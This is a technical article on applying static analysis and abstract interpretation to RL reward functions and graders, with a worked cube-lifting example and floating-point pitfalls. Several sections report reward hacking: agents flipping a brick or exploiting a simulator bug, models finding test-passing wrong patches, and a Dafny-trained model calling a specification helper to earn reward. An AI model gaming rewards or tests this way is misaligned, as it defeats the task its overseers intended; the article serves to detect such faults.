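# Program analysis of reinforcement learning reward code

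## Reward code and the limits of automatic analysis

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program, the agent, takes an action, receives a number that rates the result, and adjusts itself to get higher numbers later. The environment is everything outside the agent, and a state is a description of the environment at one moment, such as the joint angles of a robot arm and the positions of the objects in front of it. Much robotics research replaces the physical environment with a simulator, a program that uses a model of physics to compute the next state from the present state and the agent's action.

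The number that arrives at each step is the reward. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on the field, defines the agent's goal as the largest expected return. In the simplest case the return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, which runs from a starting state to a final step n:

G = R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ

Reward code is the program that computes each reward. For a robot, it may be a few lines of arithmetic on positions and speeds. For a language model that writes software, it may run a set of tests on what the model wrote. Reward code that scores a language model's output in this way is called a grader. Sutton and Barto place the reward computation outside the agent because it defines the task, and the agent must not be able to alter it at will. But the code may still define a different task from the one its designers had in mind.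 Software engineers have spent decades building tools that look for faults in programs, and the question is how much those tools can find in reward code.

### Why training finds faults that ordinary use would not

When a sequence of actions happens to raise the return, the learning algorithm makes that sequence more likely. The agent can therefore learn to trigger a fault in every episode, even if random behaviour would trigger it only once in a million. In most other software, a fault that only a strange input triggers can go unnoticed for years, because the people supplying the inputs have no interest in breaking the program.

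In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained agents to control a robot arm, simulated in the physics engine MuJoCo, that had to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another within 150 steps of 50 milliseconds each. Agents rewarded only for a finished stack made no progress from ordinary starting positions, so the team added partial rewards: 0.125 for bringing the fingers to the brick, 0.25 for having the brick at least 3 cm above the table, and 1 for the stack. The researchers wrote that the brick could be that high only if the arm was holding it. One version of the reward they tried during design measured the height from the wrong point on the brick, and the agent learned to flip the brick over.

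Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) retell the story in *Specification gaming* and describe a reward for the height of the brick's bottom face. A reply in the discussion on the forum LessWrong corrected this: the agent received a fixed bonus once the face was above 3 cm, and further height earned nothing. The correction matters for analysing the code because a fixed bonus above a threshold is a branch, an "if" whose condition depends on one input value.

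Faults in reward code matter more with a better optimiser. Krakovna and colleagues argue that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate solution, far from the intended one, that a poorer algorithm would miss. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) measured this effect for graders. It took 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software issues with tests that a fix must pass, and had language models look for patches that pass the tests but behave differently from the reference fix. Claude Sonnet 4 found one for 22.4% of the tasks, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 found one for an average of 57.8% over three runs. A patch can differ from the reference and still be a reasonable fix, so neither figure is quite a rate of wrong answers. But both models were judged by the same criterion, so the number of faults found evidently depends on which model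 does the search.

A grader's accuracy on a fixed set of examples is a poor guide to how it will perform in training. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) trained models on mathematics with several graders and, at each checkpoint, had GPT-4o re-mark the answers to 1,000 training questions as an independent check. One grader, a small language model fine-tuned for marking, had done well on static tests. When it was used in training, the independent score fell steeply towards the end and the run collapsed. Training with the rule-based grader, which is ordinary code, did not show this instability.

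Agents sometimes exploit flaws outside the reward code. Krakovna and colleagues also describe a simulated robot that was meant to walk but instead exploited a bug in the physics simulation to hook its legs together and slide along the ground. Analyzing the reward function alone would not reveal such a bug.

### A made-up reward function

The following task is invented, and small enough to check by hand. A robot must carry a 6 cm cube to a goal on a table. At each step the simulator supplies four numbers:

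- d, the distance from the cube's underside to the goal, from 0 to 2 m
- v, the speed of the hand, from 0 to 3 m/s
- e, the effort of the motors, from 0 to 50
- h, the height of the cube's underside above the table, from 0 to 1 m

The reward code is this:

```
def reward(d, v, e, h):
    r = 1 / (d + 0.01) + v / (e + 1)
    if h > 0.05:
        r = r + 10
    return r
```

The 1/(d + 0.01) term grows as the cube nears the goal and reaches 100 when d is 0. The v/(e + 1) term favours quick movement with little effort and never exceeds 3. The bonus of 10 is meant to encourage lifting. The designers regard any reward above 105 as a sign that something has gone wrong and want an alarm if the code can produce such a reward.

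This reward code has the same fault as the Lego example. If "underside" means the face that was at the bottom when the episode began, the robot can earn the bonus by tipping the cube upside down. That face is then 6 cm up, so the condition h > 0.05 holds and the robot receives the bonus at every step, although the cube has not left the table. With the cube motionless half a metre from the goal, the robot earns just under 2 per step if the cube is the right way up and just under 12 if it is upside down, so the trick adds about 1,000 to the total reward over 100 steps. Carrying the cube to the goal would earn far more, but a robot that cannot yet carry anything will find the trick first.

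### What no tool can decide

Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 dissertation that no program can correctly answer any non-trivial behavioural question for every program. A question is non-trivial if the answer is yes for some programs and no for others, and behavioural if the answer depends only on what a program does when it runs, not on how it is written. "Can this reward exceed 105?" is such a question. Suppose a reward function first runs an arbitrary program P and then returns 1,000. The reward exceeds 105 if and only if P finishes, so a tool that could always answer the reward question could also determine whether any program finishes. Alan Turing had shown in the 1930s that no program can do that. Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, in *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, prove a version of Rice's theorem both for analysers, which look for true statements about a program,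 and for verifiers, which check a statement that someone supplies.

The theorem rules out a single tool that is right about all programs, but a reader can still work out the correct answer for the five lines above by hand. Bertrand Meyer, a software engineer, makes the same point about termination in Communications of the ACM, writing that an analyser can give correct answers for very large classes of programs, particularly with some hints from the programmer.

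The limit does not apply to code that has no loops and works on numbers of a fixed width, such as 32 bits. This code has finitely many inputs and always finishes, so a tool could in principle try every input, but in practice this can take far too long. Each of the four ranges in the cube task contains roughly a billion 32-bit floating-point values, which makes about 10³⁶ combinations. A machine that tried a billion combinations per second would need more than 10¹⁹ years.

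Solvers avoid this by reasoning about formulas instead of listing inputs, and they are often fast. However, no known method is fast on every formula, and running time grows with the complexity of the question. *On the Complexity of the Quantified Bit-Vector Arithmetic with Binary Encoding* (2016) concerns formulas over fixed-width numbers that mix "for every" and "there exists", as in "is there a hand speed that keeps the reward below 105 whatever the other inputs are?" Deciding whether such formulas are true is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. When the bit-widths are written in binary, the problem is NEXPTIME-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the formula's length. The designers' question, whether any input pushes the reward over 105, has a simpler form, and these results do not apply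 to it.

### Missed faults and false alarms

There are four possible cases when a tool checks the cube reward, depending on whether the tool raises the alarm and whether the reward can exceed 105.

| | Tool raises the alarm | Tool raises no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward can exceed 105** | caught fault | missed fault |
| **Reward cannot exceed 105** | false alarm | correct pass |

An analysis is sound if it never declares a property true when some execution in its model violates the property. In the table, a sound analysis leaves the "missed fault" cell empty. An analysis is complete if it raises no false alarms. Soundness is relative to the model, so a tool that treats computer numbers as exact real numbers can be sound and still miss a fault caused by rounding.

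A simple tool raises a false alarm when it adds up the largest value of each term and gets 100 + 3 + 10 = 113. These values never occur together, because the goal is on the table and a cube whose underside is at the goal cannot also have its underside 5 cm up. Engineers also use "false alarm" for a warning about something that can happen but does no harm. Identifying that kind of false alarm takes judgement more than logic.

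Meyer points out that soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone. A tool that flags every program is sound because it misses no faults, and one that flags nothing is complete because it gives no false alarms, but neither is useful. People therefore measure how far a tool falls short, usually with two fractions given in course slides from the University of Washington. Precision is the share of alarms that are real, caught / (caught + false alarms), and equals 1 for a complete tool. Recall is the share of real faults that the tool catches, caught / (caught + missed), and equals 1 for a sound tool.

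The word "sound" can describe two different guarantees. Yannis Smaragdakis, of the University of Athens, defines an analysis as sound if whatever it claims is true. A sound analysis that certifies programs as free of a fault therefore misses no faults, while one that reports programs as having the fault raises no false alarms. For a reward, the claim of interest is nearly always that something cannot happen, so "sound" here means no missed faults.

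### Ways round the limit

In *Static Program Analysis*, Møller and Schwartzbach conclude from Turing's and Rice's results that automated reasoning about software generally has to approximate. A tool can either overestimate or underestimate the set of behaviors a program can have.

An over-approximation describes every possible behaviour of the program and perhaps some impossible ones. If nothing in the description exceeds 105, no run of the program does. If something does, as 113 did, the designers still have to find out whether the program can produce it. Abstract interpretation over-approximates when it replaces each exact value with a range, and so do sound checks for overflow and division by zero. Taint analysis, which tracks the inputs that can influence an output, usually over-approximates too, listing too many inputs rather than too few. Invariants, conditions that hold in every state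 the environment can reach, remove impossible cases from an over-approximation while keeping it sound.

An under-approximation covers only behaviours that can occur, and perhaps not all of them. Testing is the familiar example, since a failing test reveals a fault but passing tests don't prove there are none. Other examples include random testing of reward code, falsification (in which an optimiser searches simulations for a run that breaks a requirement), and checking a grader by feeding it wrong answers. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes checking graders with wrong answers before training begins, whereas earlier work trained a model first and diagnosed the damage afterwards.

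Tests that call the reward function directly can find behavior that is real for the function but a false alarm for the task. For example, a random tester may well try d = 0 with h = 1. The code returns at least 110 for that input, but that input never occurs on the table.

The University of Washington slides sort tools by the answers they can give. Verification returns "might be wrong" or "is right", and linting returns "is wrong" or "might be right". This description of linting is generous, because linters can also flag correct code. Meyer mentions Lint, the old C checker that linting is named after, when warning that false alarms make an analyser useless because developers stop reading its output.

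A tool may also answer "don't know". Lecture notes from King's College London point out that allowing this answer makes even the halting problem decidable, since a tool could give it every time. Such a tool is useful only if it rarely does so. Symbolic execution with an SMT solver is a method of this kind. It follows one path through the program's branches, records the condition that inputs must meet to take that path, and passes the condition to the solver. The solver finds inputs that meet the condition, proves that none exist, or gives up. The cube reward has two paths, one with the bonus and one without, so a tool can cover both and obtain a proof. Code with loops can have an unlimited number of paths, and a tool that explores only some of them is under-approximating again.

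Wellesley College's *Rice's Theorem Meets Program Analysis* (2007) lists restricted systems and conservative approximation as the practical responses to Rice's theorem. Banning unbounded loops and recursion from reward code sacrifices some convenience but makes many questions about the program decidable. Short reward functions often meet this restriction already, but the simulator that supplies their inputs generally does not.

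### Range, reads and intent

Designers can ask which values the reward can take, which simulator variables affect it, and whether a high reward means that the robot did the job. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. The upside-down cube earns about 12 per step, so the reward passes a check against 105. The variables that the code reads are d, v, e and h, as the designers intended. Both results are correct, but neither reveals that the robot is flipping the cube. Nothing in the five lines of code implies that an upside-down cube should not count as lifted. Someone has to add that requirement, for example by specifying that the bonus is due only while the gripper holds the cube, before a tool can check it.

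Formal proof also cannot guarantee that a rewarded program solves the intended problem. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) trained a language model to write programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier checks each program against a written specification, and rewarded the model when the check succeeded. Some programs in the training logs met the specification but left the problem unsolved. In a task about the remaining area of a farm, the specification included a helper function that computed the required output, and the model earned its reward by calling the helper. The verifier was correct to accept this program because it met the specification, so a better verifier would have accepted it too. The paper selected such cases from its logs and does not report how often they occurred.

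## Bounding the range of a reward with abstract interpretation

To check a reward's range, a tool needs only the code, a range for each input and a limit for the output. The usual method is abstract interpretation, a theory that Patrick and Radhia Cousot formalised in the late 1970s. An analyser built on this theory goes through the program line by line, as a computer would, but it tracks descriptions of many values at once, such as "d is between 0 and 2" instead of "d is 0.37". The kind of description it uses is called its abstract domain. The simplest domain in common use is the interval, which gives each variable a lowest and a highest value.

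### Abstraction, concretisation and soundness

Two functions link sets of values with their descriptions. Abstraction, written α, takes a set and returns the tightest description of it. For intervals, α({0.2, 0.5, 1.9}) is [0.2, 1.9]. Concretisation, written γ, takes a description and returns every value it allows, so γ([0.2, 1.9]) contains 1.0 although the original set did not. Such extra values make the description an over-approximation and can cause false alarms.

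Each operation f in the program needs a counterpart, f#, that takes and returns descriptions. The counterpart is sound if, for every description a,

f(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(f#(a))

When the real operation runs on any values that the description allows, the results must lie inside the new description. If every operation obeys this rule, a sequence of them does too, because each step keeps every possible value, though it may add impossible ones.

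The tightest sound counterpart of f maps a to α(f(γ(a))). Most analysers use the tightest counterpart for each instruction and chain them together. Monniaux (2010) points out in *Automatic Modular Abstractions for Template Numerical Constraints* that the chain can be looser than the tightest counterpart of the whole sequence. His example is y = x followed by z = x − y. Here z is always 0, but if x lies in [0, 1], the chained counterparts put y in [0, 1] and z in [−1, 1].

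These are the interval rules that short reward functions need most often, for x in [a, b] and y in [p, q]:

| Operation | Interval of the result |
|---|---|
| x + y | [a + p, b + q] |
| x − y | [a − q, b − p] |
| x × y | from the smallest to the largest of ap, aq, bp and bq |
| x / y | [a, b] × [1/q, 1/p], if [p, q] does not contain 0 |
| exp(x) | [exp(a), exp(b)] |
| √x | [√a, √b], if a ≥ 0 |
| clip(x, lo, hi) | [clip(a, lo, hi), clip(b, lo, hi)] |

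The last three rules are simple because these functions never decrease as x grows, so applying them to the endpoints of the input interval gives the endpoints of the output interval. In floating-point arithmetic, the analyser must also round lower endpoints down and upper endpoints up, as Chapoutot (2018) notes in *Interval Slopes as a Numerical Abstract Domain for Floating-Point Variables*.

### The cube reward, line by line

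For the cube reward, the designers supply the ranges of d, v, e and h, and the rules give the rest:

```
d + 0.01               [0.01, 2.01]
1 / (d + 0.01)         [0.497, 100]
e + 1                  [1, 51]
v / (e + 1)            [0, 3]
r before the test      [0.497, 103]
r if h > 0.05          [10.497, 113]
r at the return        [0.497, 113]
```

The last line is a join. Two paths through the code, one with the bonus and one without, meet at the return statement, and the analyser replaces their intervals with the smallest interval that contains both. This has the same effect as adding a bonus in [0, 10]. The upper bound is again 113, the sum of the largest terms, so the analyser repeats the false alarm at 105.

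The interval arithmetic introduces no error here because each variable occurs in it only once. The function does return 113 for d = 0, v = 3, e = 0 and h = 1, but this input never occurs on the table. A more precise domain would also give 113 unless someone supplied more facts about the inputs.

Joins also cause false alarms. Monniaux gives a program that sets x to 1 on one branch and to −1 on the other, and then sets x to 2 if x equals 0. The last assignment can never run. But the join of the two branches is [−1, 1], which contains 0, so an interval analyser puts the final x in [−1, 2]. Reward code that uses ±1 for success and failure and tests the flag later can trigger the same false alarm. An analyser can avoid it by keeping the branches apart until the end, but the number of paths can double at every "if". For the single "if" in the cube reward, this adds almost no work.

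### Loops and widening

Designers may want a bound on the return as well. A loop adds it up:

```
total = 0
t = 0
while t < 100:
    d, v, e, h = simulate()
    total = total + reward(d, v, e, h)
    t = t + 1
```

At the top of the loop, total starts at [0, 0]. The join gives [0, 113] after one pass, [0, 226] after two and [0, 339] after three. A hundred passes would be enough here, but the analyser might never finish on a loop with no fixed limit. Widening forces it to stop by comparing the descriptions from two successive passes and replacing any bound that is still growing with infinity, so total becomes [0, ∞). The analyser then runs the body once more to confirm that no value falls outside this range.

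That bound is sound but useless. The same step expands the range of t to [0, ∞), but only values of t below 100 can enter the loop body, so one further pass, called narrowing, brings the range back to [0, 100]. Narrowing can't tighten the bound on total because the code never compares total with anything.

The analyser could repeat the body a hundred times without widening and get an upper bound of 11,300. It could also use a domain that can represent the inequality total ≤ 113t, such as polyhedra, which describe sets of values with any number of linear inequalities. After one pass, the polyhedron is defined by total ≤ 113t, total ≥ 0.497t and t ≤ 1. After the next pass, only the bound on t has changed. The standard widening for polyhedra keeps the inequalities that did not change and drops the others, so both bounds on total remain. When the loop ends, t is 100, so total lies in [49.7, 11,300].

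Narrowing also fails on some counters. Monniaux describes an index that goes up by one in only some iterations and returns to 0 when it reaches 10. Reward code might use a similar counter for how many steps the robot has held the cube. Widening takes the index to [0, ∞), and narrowing leaves it there. Because some iterations leave the index unchanged, any value in the overly wide interval can carry over to the next iteration, so narrowing cannot rule it out. A common fix is widening with thresholds. The analyser first collects the constants that the code compares with the index, then widens to the next constant instead of to infinity. This gives the correct interval, [0, 9], but fails if the code computes the limit instead of stating it as a constant.

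Giving the analysis a more precise input can also make its result less precise. Monniaux shows this with a variant where the index rises on every iteration. If the index may start anywhere from 0 to 9, the analysis returns the exact range [0, 9], but if it always starts at 0, the analysis returns [0, ∞). Designers who tighten an input range may therefore see a new alarm.

### Correlations that intervals lose

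Separate intervals for two variables don't record which of their values occur together. Suppose the reward for progress is the old distance to the goal minus the new one, and in each step the hand can bring the cube at most 5 cm closer and never moves it away. The true range of the reward, in meters, is [0, 0.05]. If the old distance is in [0, 2], the interval rules give [−0.05, 2] for the new distance and [−2, 2.05] for the reward, which is about eighty times as wide as the true range.

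The loss also occurs within a single expression. Robotics rewards often contain a term such as exp(−x²), which peaks at 1 when the error x is 0. If the code computes the square as x * x and x lies in [−1, 1], the multiplication rule gives [−1, 1], even though a square cannot be negative. The analysis then gives the exponential an upper bound of about 2.72 instead of 1. A special rule for squares would fix this case.

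Splitting the inputs helps more generally. Chapoutot examines x(1 − x) + 1, whose largest value is 1.25 both for x in [−1, 0.5] and for x in [−0.5, 0.5]. His domain describes a function by its value at the middle of the input range and the slopes of lines from there to other points of its graph. It gives an upper bound of 2.375 on the wider range and 1.75 on the narrower one. The plain interval rules give 2 and 1.75, so a domain that tracks how outputs depend on inputs does not always do better.

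### Octagons, polyhedra and zonotopes

The octagon domain keeps inequalities between pairs of variables, in the form ±x ± y ≤ c. In *The Octagon Abstract Domain*, Miné presents it as a compromise between intervals and polyhedra. Interval analysis needs time and memory proportional to the number of variables, while octagons need quadratic memory and cubic time. He writes that polyhedra in practice need memory exponential in the number of variables. The cube reward has four input variables, so an octagon for them fits in an 8 × 8 table, and even a polyhedron takes little time or memory.

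The amount of computation matters when the analysis includes a large program. The designers of Astrée, an analyser for safety-critical control software, chose octagons over polyhedra for speed and because the polyhedron domain did not support floating-point arithmetic. According to *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software*, the programs they analysed still had too many variables for a single octagon to cover. A simulator would present the same difficulty.

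Octagons can be much slower than intervals and only slightly more precise. In *Analyzing the Analyzers*, Zheng and Yao (2026) took 2,006 formulas that two C program analysers had produced, and compared the number of states each formula allows with the number its tightest abstraction allows. Mean precision was 76.1% for intervals and 77.2% for octagons, while the median analysis took 0.48 seconds and 4.65 seconds respectively. A domain that tracks individual bits was more precise than both, at 85.7%. The formulas concern fixed-width integers, and Zheng and Yao dropped 1,094 others because counting their states took too long. Reward code consists mostly of floating-point arithmetic, so the percentages may not carry over, but they do suggest trying intervals first.

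Zonotopes keep correlations differently. The analyser writes each variable as a sum

x = x₀ + x₁ε₁ + x₂ε₂ + …

where the x's with subscripts are known numbers and each ε, a "noise symbol", is an unknown between −1 and 1. Two variables that depend on the same uncertain input share a symbol. In the progress example the old distance is 1 + ε₁ and the movement is 0.025 + 0.025ε₂, so the new distance is 0.975 + ε₁ − 0.025ε₂. When the code subtracts new from old, ε₁ cancels and 0.025 + 0.025ε₂ remains, which is exactly [0, 0.05]. The set of points that such sums can reach is a zonotope, a polyhedron that is symmetric about its centre.

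*A Zonotopic Framework for Functional Abstractions* (Goubault and Putot, 2009) develops the theory behind an early version of this domain in Fluctuat, an industrial analyser of numerical programs. One example approximates √x by a quadratic formula for x between 1 and 2, squares the result and subtracts x. The true difference lies between −0.066 and 0. The domain gives a range of −0.182 to 0.078, while the plain interval rules give roughly −1.61 to 2.07. The coefficient of the noise symbol for x also suggests which input to test. In this example it suggests x = 2, where the error is largest.

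The same paper gives an example where a smaller zonotope leads to a looser bound. A function returns x + 1 when x is at least 0 and x − 1 otherwise, and the caller subtracts x from the result, which always leaves 1 or −1. The smallest zonotope around the function's outputs no longer contains the noise symbol for x, so the subtraction can't cancel x and the analyser computes [−3, 3]. A larger zonotope that keeps the symbol gives [−1, 1]. In general, two zonotopes have no single best join, so an analyser has to choose one. *Quadratic Zonotopes* (2014) extends the domain with products of noise symbols, so that multiplication loses less precision.

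Zonotopes are weakest at handling conditional tests. *A Logical Product Approach to Zonotope Intersection* (Ghorbal, Goubault and Putot, 2010) gives an example that starts with x in [0, 10] and y = x² − x. If y is at least 0, the program sets y to x/10, and otherwise it sets y to x² + 2. The second branch runs only when x is between 0 and 1, so the final y is never above 3. Intervals, octagons, polyhedra and plain zonotopes all give an upper bound of at least 102, because none of them can turn the condition on y into a condition on x. The paper pairs zonotopes with a second domain that records constraints on the noise symbols. With intervals as the second domain, the upper bound is 9.72. Reward code contains many such tests, since it usually computes a distance and then compares it with a threshold.

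### What the domains can do with one extra fact

Suppose the designers know that the motors' effort is always at least twice the hand's speed, e ≥ 2v. Then v/(e + 1) is at most v/(2v + 1), which grows with v and reaches 3/7 when v is 3. The largest possible total falls from 113 to 100 + 3/7 + 10, or about 110.43. The analysis still raises the alarm, correctly for these inputs, because removing it requires a relation between d and h that comes from the physics of the table.

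Not every domain can hold the new fact. The table gives the lowest upper bound that each domain's description allows.

| Domain | What it keeps of e ≥ 2v | Upper bound on the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | nothing | 113 |
| Octagons | v ≤ e | 110.75 |
| Polyhedra | all of it | 110.43 |
| Zonotopes alone | nothing | 113 |

With intervals, the inequality tightens the range of e only if v is split into slices. For speeds between 1 and 1.5 m/s, for example, the inequality forces e to be at least 2, so the speed term is at most 1.5/3. Six slices of this width lower the upper bound on the speed term to 0.5, and thirty slices lower it to 0.442, which is close to 3/7.

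Octagons allow only the coefficients −1, 0 and +1, as *The Parma Polyhedra Library* explains, so they cannot represent the coefficient 2. They can represent the weaker inequality v ≤ e, which limits the speed term to 3/4. The analyser finds this bound only if its division rule uses the relation between the numerator and the denominator. A rule that only divides their separate ranges will return 3 again.

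Polyhedra have the same problem with division, which is not a linear operation, and Ghorbal and colleagues consider them a poor fit for non-linear code in general. Polyhedra can still prove the bound in this case. Because e + 1 is always positive, v/(e + 1) ≤ 3/7 is equivalent to the linear inequality 7v − 3e ≤ 3, which follows from e ≥ 2v and v ≤ 3. But a person or a search procedure has to propose 3/7 first.

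If the code computed e from v, the two would share a noise symbol, and a zonotope would capture the relation between them. But the designers state the relation separately, as an inequality, which is a test. Pairing the zonotope with intervals, as in the example with the bound of 9.72, does not help here because the inequality does not narrow the range of either noise symbol, so the zonotope would have to be paired with polyhedra instead.

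### Two published rewards

Interval analysis works just as well on a grader's arithmetic. Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, trained a language model to disprove false mathematical statements. Each statement has a few hypotheses and a conclusion, and the model must propose an object that satisfies the hypotheses but violates the conclusion. The reward is

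r = 0.25·H + 0.65·Q + 0.10·F − 0.30·G − 1.00·(1 − P)

H is the share of hypotheses that the object satisfies. The other letters are flags with value 0 or 1: Q for a violated conclusion, F for correct format, G for giving up by answering "NONE", and P for an answer that the checker can parse.

If the five terms are independent, r lies in [−1.30, 1.00], but the team gives the range as approximately −1 to +1. An answer could score −1.30 only if it incurred the penalties for both giving up and failing to parse. The team sorts every answer into exactly one of seven outcomes, which include giving up and parse errors separately, and scores giving up at −0.20. That score is 0.10 − 0.30, so it doesn't include the parsing penalty. Evidently the two penalties never combine, so the lowest score is −1.00. An analyser can derive the same bound if someone supplies the inequality G ≤ P, which the octagon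 domain can express.

Zouak and colleagues also prove by hand that their weights rank answers correctly. A well-formed answer that satisfies every hypothesis but does not violate the conclusion earns 0.25 + 0.10 = 0.35, while one that violates the conclusion earns at least 0.65 + 0.10 = 0.75. Interval analysis confirms this ranking if the analyser treats Q = 0 and Q = 1 as separate cases, which gives [0.10, 0.35] for Q = 0 and [0.75, 1.00] for Q = 1. Joining the cases gives the single interval [0.10, 1.00], which is too coarse to establish the ranking.

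The ordering is correct, but the reward still had a bad effect. Any well-formed wrong answer earns at least 0.10 and giving up earns −0.20, so a well-formed guess always earns more than giving up. Every statement in training was false, so giving up was never right during training. The team tested the models on 347 true theorems, using the same style of prompt as in training. The model trained with this reward recognised 33% of them as true, averaged over four runs. A model trained with a simpler reward, which gave no partial credit and no penalty for giving up, recognised 66%. The two models disproved false statements about equally well. Interval analysis could have shown before training that guessing always earns more than giving up, if someone had thought to compare the two rewards.

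Liu and Xie (2026), in *Function-Structured Reinforcement Learning with Executable Verifiers for Mathematical Reasoning*, derive a similar bound for a grader that combines eight scores. The scores for running code and passing tests add up to at most 1.80, but only a quarter of that counts when the final answer is wrong. A wrong answer therefore earns at most 0.25 + 0.45 + 0.75 = 1.45, and a correct answer in a valid format earns at least 0.10 + 1.50 = 1.60. The proof must again treat right and wrong answers separately, since an analyser that merges the two cases gets only the range [0, 4.30].

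The margin of 0.15 is small enough to justify an automatic check. If someone raised the weight on agreement between the program's output and the reported answer from 0.75 to 0.95, a wrong answer could earn 1.65 and outscore a correct one. Even with the original weights, Liu and Xie caution that the ordering holds for the total reward but not for the signals their training method computes for individual words after rescaling.

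### Arrays, libraries and learned networks

Most of the analysers described so far were built for C or for control software, while reward code is usually Python. Python type checkers such as mypy detect type errors, such as a string where the code needs a number, but don't compute numerical ranges. Mopsa, a research analyser based on abstract interpretation, supports a substantial part of Python. Any such tool needs a rule for each library function that the reward calls. Without one, the only sound assumption is that the function can return anything, and the bound becomes infinite.

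For a short reward, designers can do without an analyser and pass interval objects to the function instead of numbers. Python lets a class define its own addition and division, so the arithmetic works unchanged. The "if" can cause an error, because for h in [0, 1] the comparison h > 0.05 is true for some values and false for others. An interval class that treats this undecided comparison as false would skip the bonus and report a maximum of 103, which is below the limit of 105, so the tool would no longer be sound.

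JAX, a numerical library that can compile Python functions, makes this easier. It can convert a function into a list of elementary operations, each of which can have an interval rule. Compiled JAX code cannot use an ordinary `if` on input values, so it typically calls `where`, which chooses between two results. The interval rule for `where` is a join. PyTorch can extract a similar list of operations from many functions.

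For an array, the analyser can keep one interval for each element or a single interval for the whole array, which takes less computation but usually gives looser bounds. Either way, it needs the array's length to bound a sum. For example, a penalty might be 0.001 times the sum of the squared torques of a robot's joints, with each torque in [−50, 50]. Each square is at most 2,500, so seven joints give a penalty of at most 17.5. If the number of joints is unknown, the analyser cannot bound the sum, but it can still bound the mean.

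A range check that tracks array shapes can also catch the common mistake of subtracting a row of seven positions from a column of seven. NumPy, PyTorch and JAX subtract every element of the row from every element of the column and return 49 differences instead of 7. If positions lie between 0 and 2 m, the sum of squared differences should be at most 28 m², but the analyser would report an upper bound of 196 m².

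Some rewards call a neural network, for example to judge from a camera image whether the cube is in the gripper. The interval rules also apply to networks, since a typical layer multiplies, adds and replaces negative numbers with 0. But the bounds become looser with each layer because many units depend on the same inputs, which the rules ignore. Even for a tiny network that computes |x| as max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0), the rules give the range [0, 2] for x in [−1, 1], although |x| is at most 1. Libraries such as auto_LiRPA for PyTorch and jax_verify for JAX give tighter bounds by keeping linear relations between units. If only the reward needs a bound, limiting the network's output to a fixed range is simpler.

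### Clamping the reward

The same trick works on the whole reward. If the last line of the cube reward returned clip(r, 0, 105), the clipping rule would give an upper bound of 105 for every finite value, whatever came before. The designers' alarm would go quiet, and no analysis of the other lines would be necessary. (A NaN, the result of an undefined operation such as 0/0, can pass through a clamp unchanged.)

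The bound does not identify which inputs reach it. Suppose the designers choose a lower cap and return clip(r, 0, 10), so the reward provably stays within [0, 10]. The bonus alone is 10 and the closeness term is always positive, so a robot that tips the cube upside down anywhere on the table earns the maximum at every step. Carrying the cube to the goal would have earned about ten times the bonus without the clamp, but now it can earn no more than tipping the cube over.

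## Overflow, division by zero and not-a-number values

A clamp bounds every finite reward, but computers can also store values that are not finite. Almost all processors follow the IEEE 754 standard, which represents a number as a sign, a fixed count of binary digits and an exponent. It also defines +∞, −∞ and NaN. *The pitfalls of verifying floating-point computations* (Monniaux, 2008) describes when each arises. A result too large for the format overflows to infinity, and dividing a non-zero number by zero also gives infinity. Operations that give NaN include 0/0, ∞ − ∞ and √−1. A program can set the processor to raise an error in these cases, but by default the program continues with the special value.

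Other results are only slightly wrong, because each basic operation rounds the exact answer to a number that the format can hold, normally the nearest one. Rounding breaks some rules of algebra. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, (10²⁰ + 1) − 10²⁰ is 0, while (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 1 is 1.

Rounding can produce a NaN that exact arithmetic would not. Collavizza, Michel and Rueher (2015), in *Searching critical values for floating-point programs*, examined a C function that computes a triangle's area from its sides and ends with a square root. The number under the root should never be negative, but a floating-point solver found sides of about 5.517, 4.711 and 0.807 for which rounding makes it −0.00001, so the root is NaN. A rewritten formula that loses less accuracy can also produce a negative number under the root.

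Robotics rewards can fail in the same way. To measure how well a gripper lines up with an object, the code may take the arccosine of the dot product of two unit vectors. The dot product should be at most 1, but if rounding makes it 1.0000001, the arccosine is NaN. This error can occur only when the alignment is nearly perfect, which is when the reward should be highest.

### Range and precision of the common formats

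Training on graphics processors often uses 16-bit numbers to save memory and time. The two common 16-bit formats are half precision, which is part of IEEE 754, and bfloat16, which has the range of 32-bit numbers but stores fewer digits.

| Format | Largest finite number | Gap between 100 and the next number |
|---|---|---|
| half precision (16 bits) | 65,504 | 0.0625 |
| bfloat16 (16 bits) | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.5 |
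| single precision (32 bits) | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.000008 |
| double precision (64 bits) | 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

Suppose a robot earns 100 per step for 1,000 steps, and the code keeps a running total. In half precision, the total becomes infinite before the episode ends. In bfloat16, it stops growing at 32,768, because the next representable number is 33,024 and adding 100 rounds back down. An agent that reaches this point early can't increase its total during the rest of the episode, and a check for infinity or NaN would not detect the bfloat16 error.

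### The cube reward without the "+ 1"

Suppose someone removes the "+ 1" from the speed term of the cube reward:

```
r = 1 / (d + 0.01) + v / e
```

If the motors are off but the hand is still moving, e is 0, v is positive and the reward is infinite. If the motors are off and the hand is at rest, as may well be the case at the start of every episode, the term is 0/0 and the reward is NaN.

A divisor close to 0 can also cause problems. With v = 3, half precision overflows once e falls below about 0.00005. Even without overflow, a speed of 1 m/s with an effort of 0.001 gives a reward of 1,000, ten times the reward for bringing the cube to the goal.

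Plain Python raises an error for both kinds of division by zero, but it evaluates `1e308 * 10` as infinity without an error or warning. NumPy returns infinity or NaN with a warning, which Python normally prints only once for each line of code. PyTorch and JAX return these values without a warning. The same line of reward code can therefore behave differently depending on the type of number it receives. A division by zero will raise an error when designers test the reward function with ordinary Python numbers, but training will continue if the simulator later supplies NumPy numbers.

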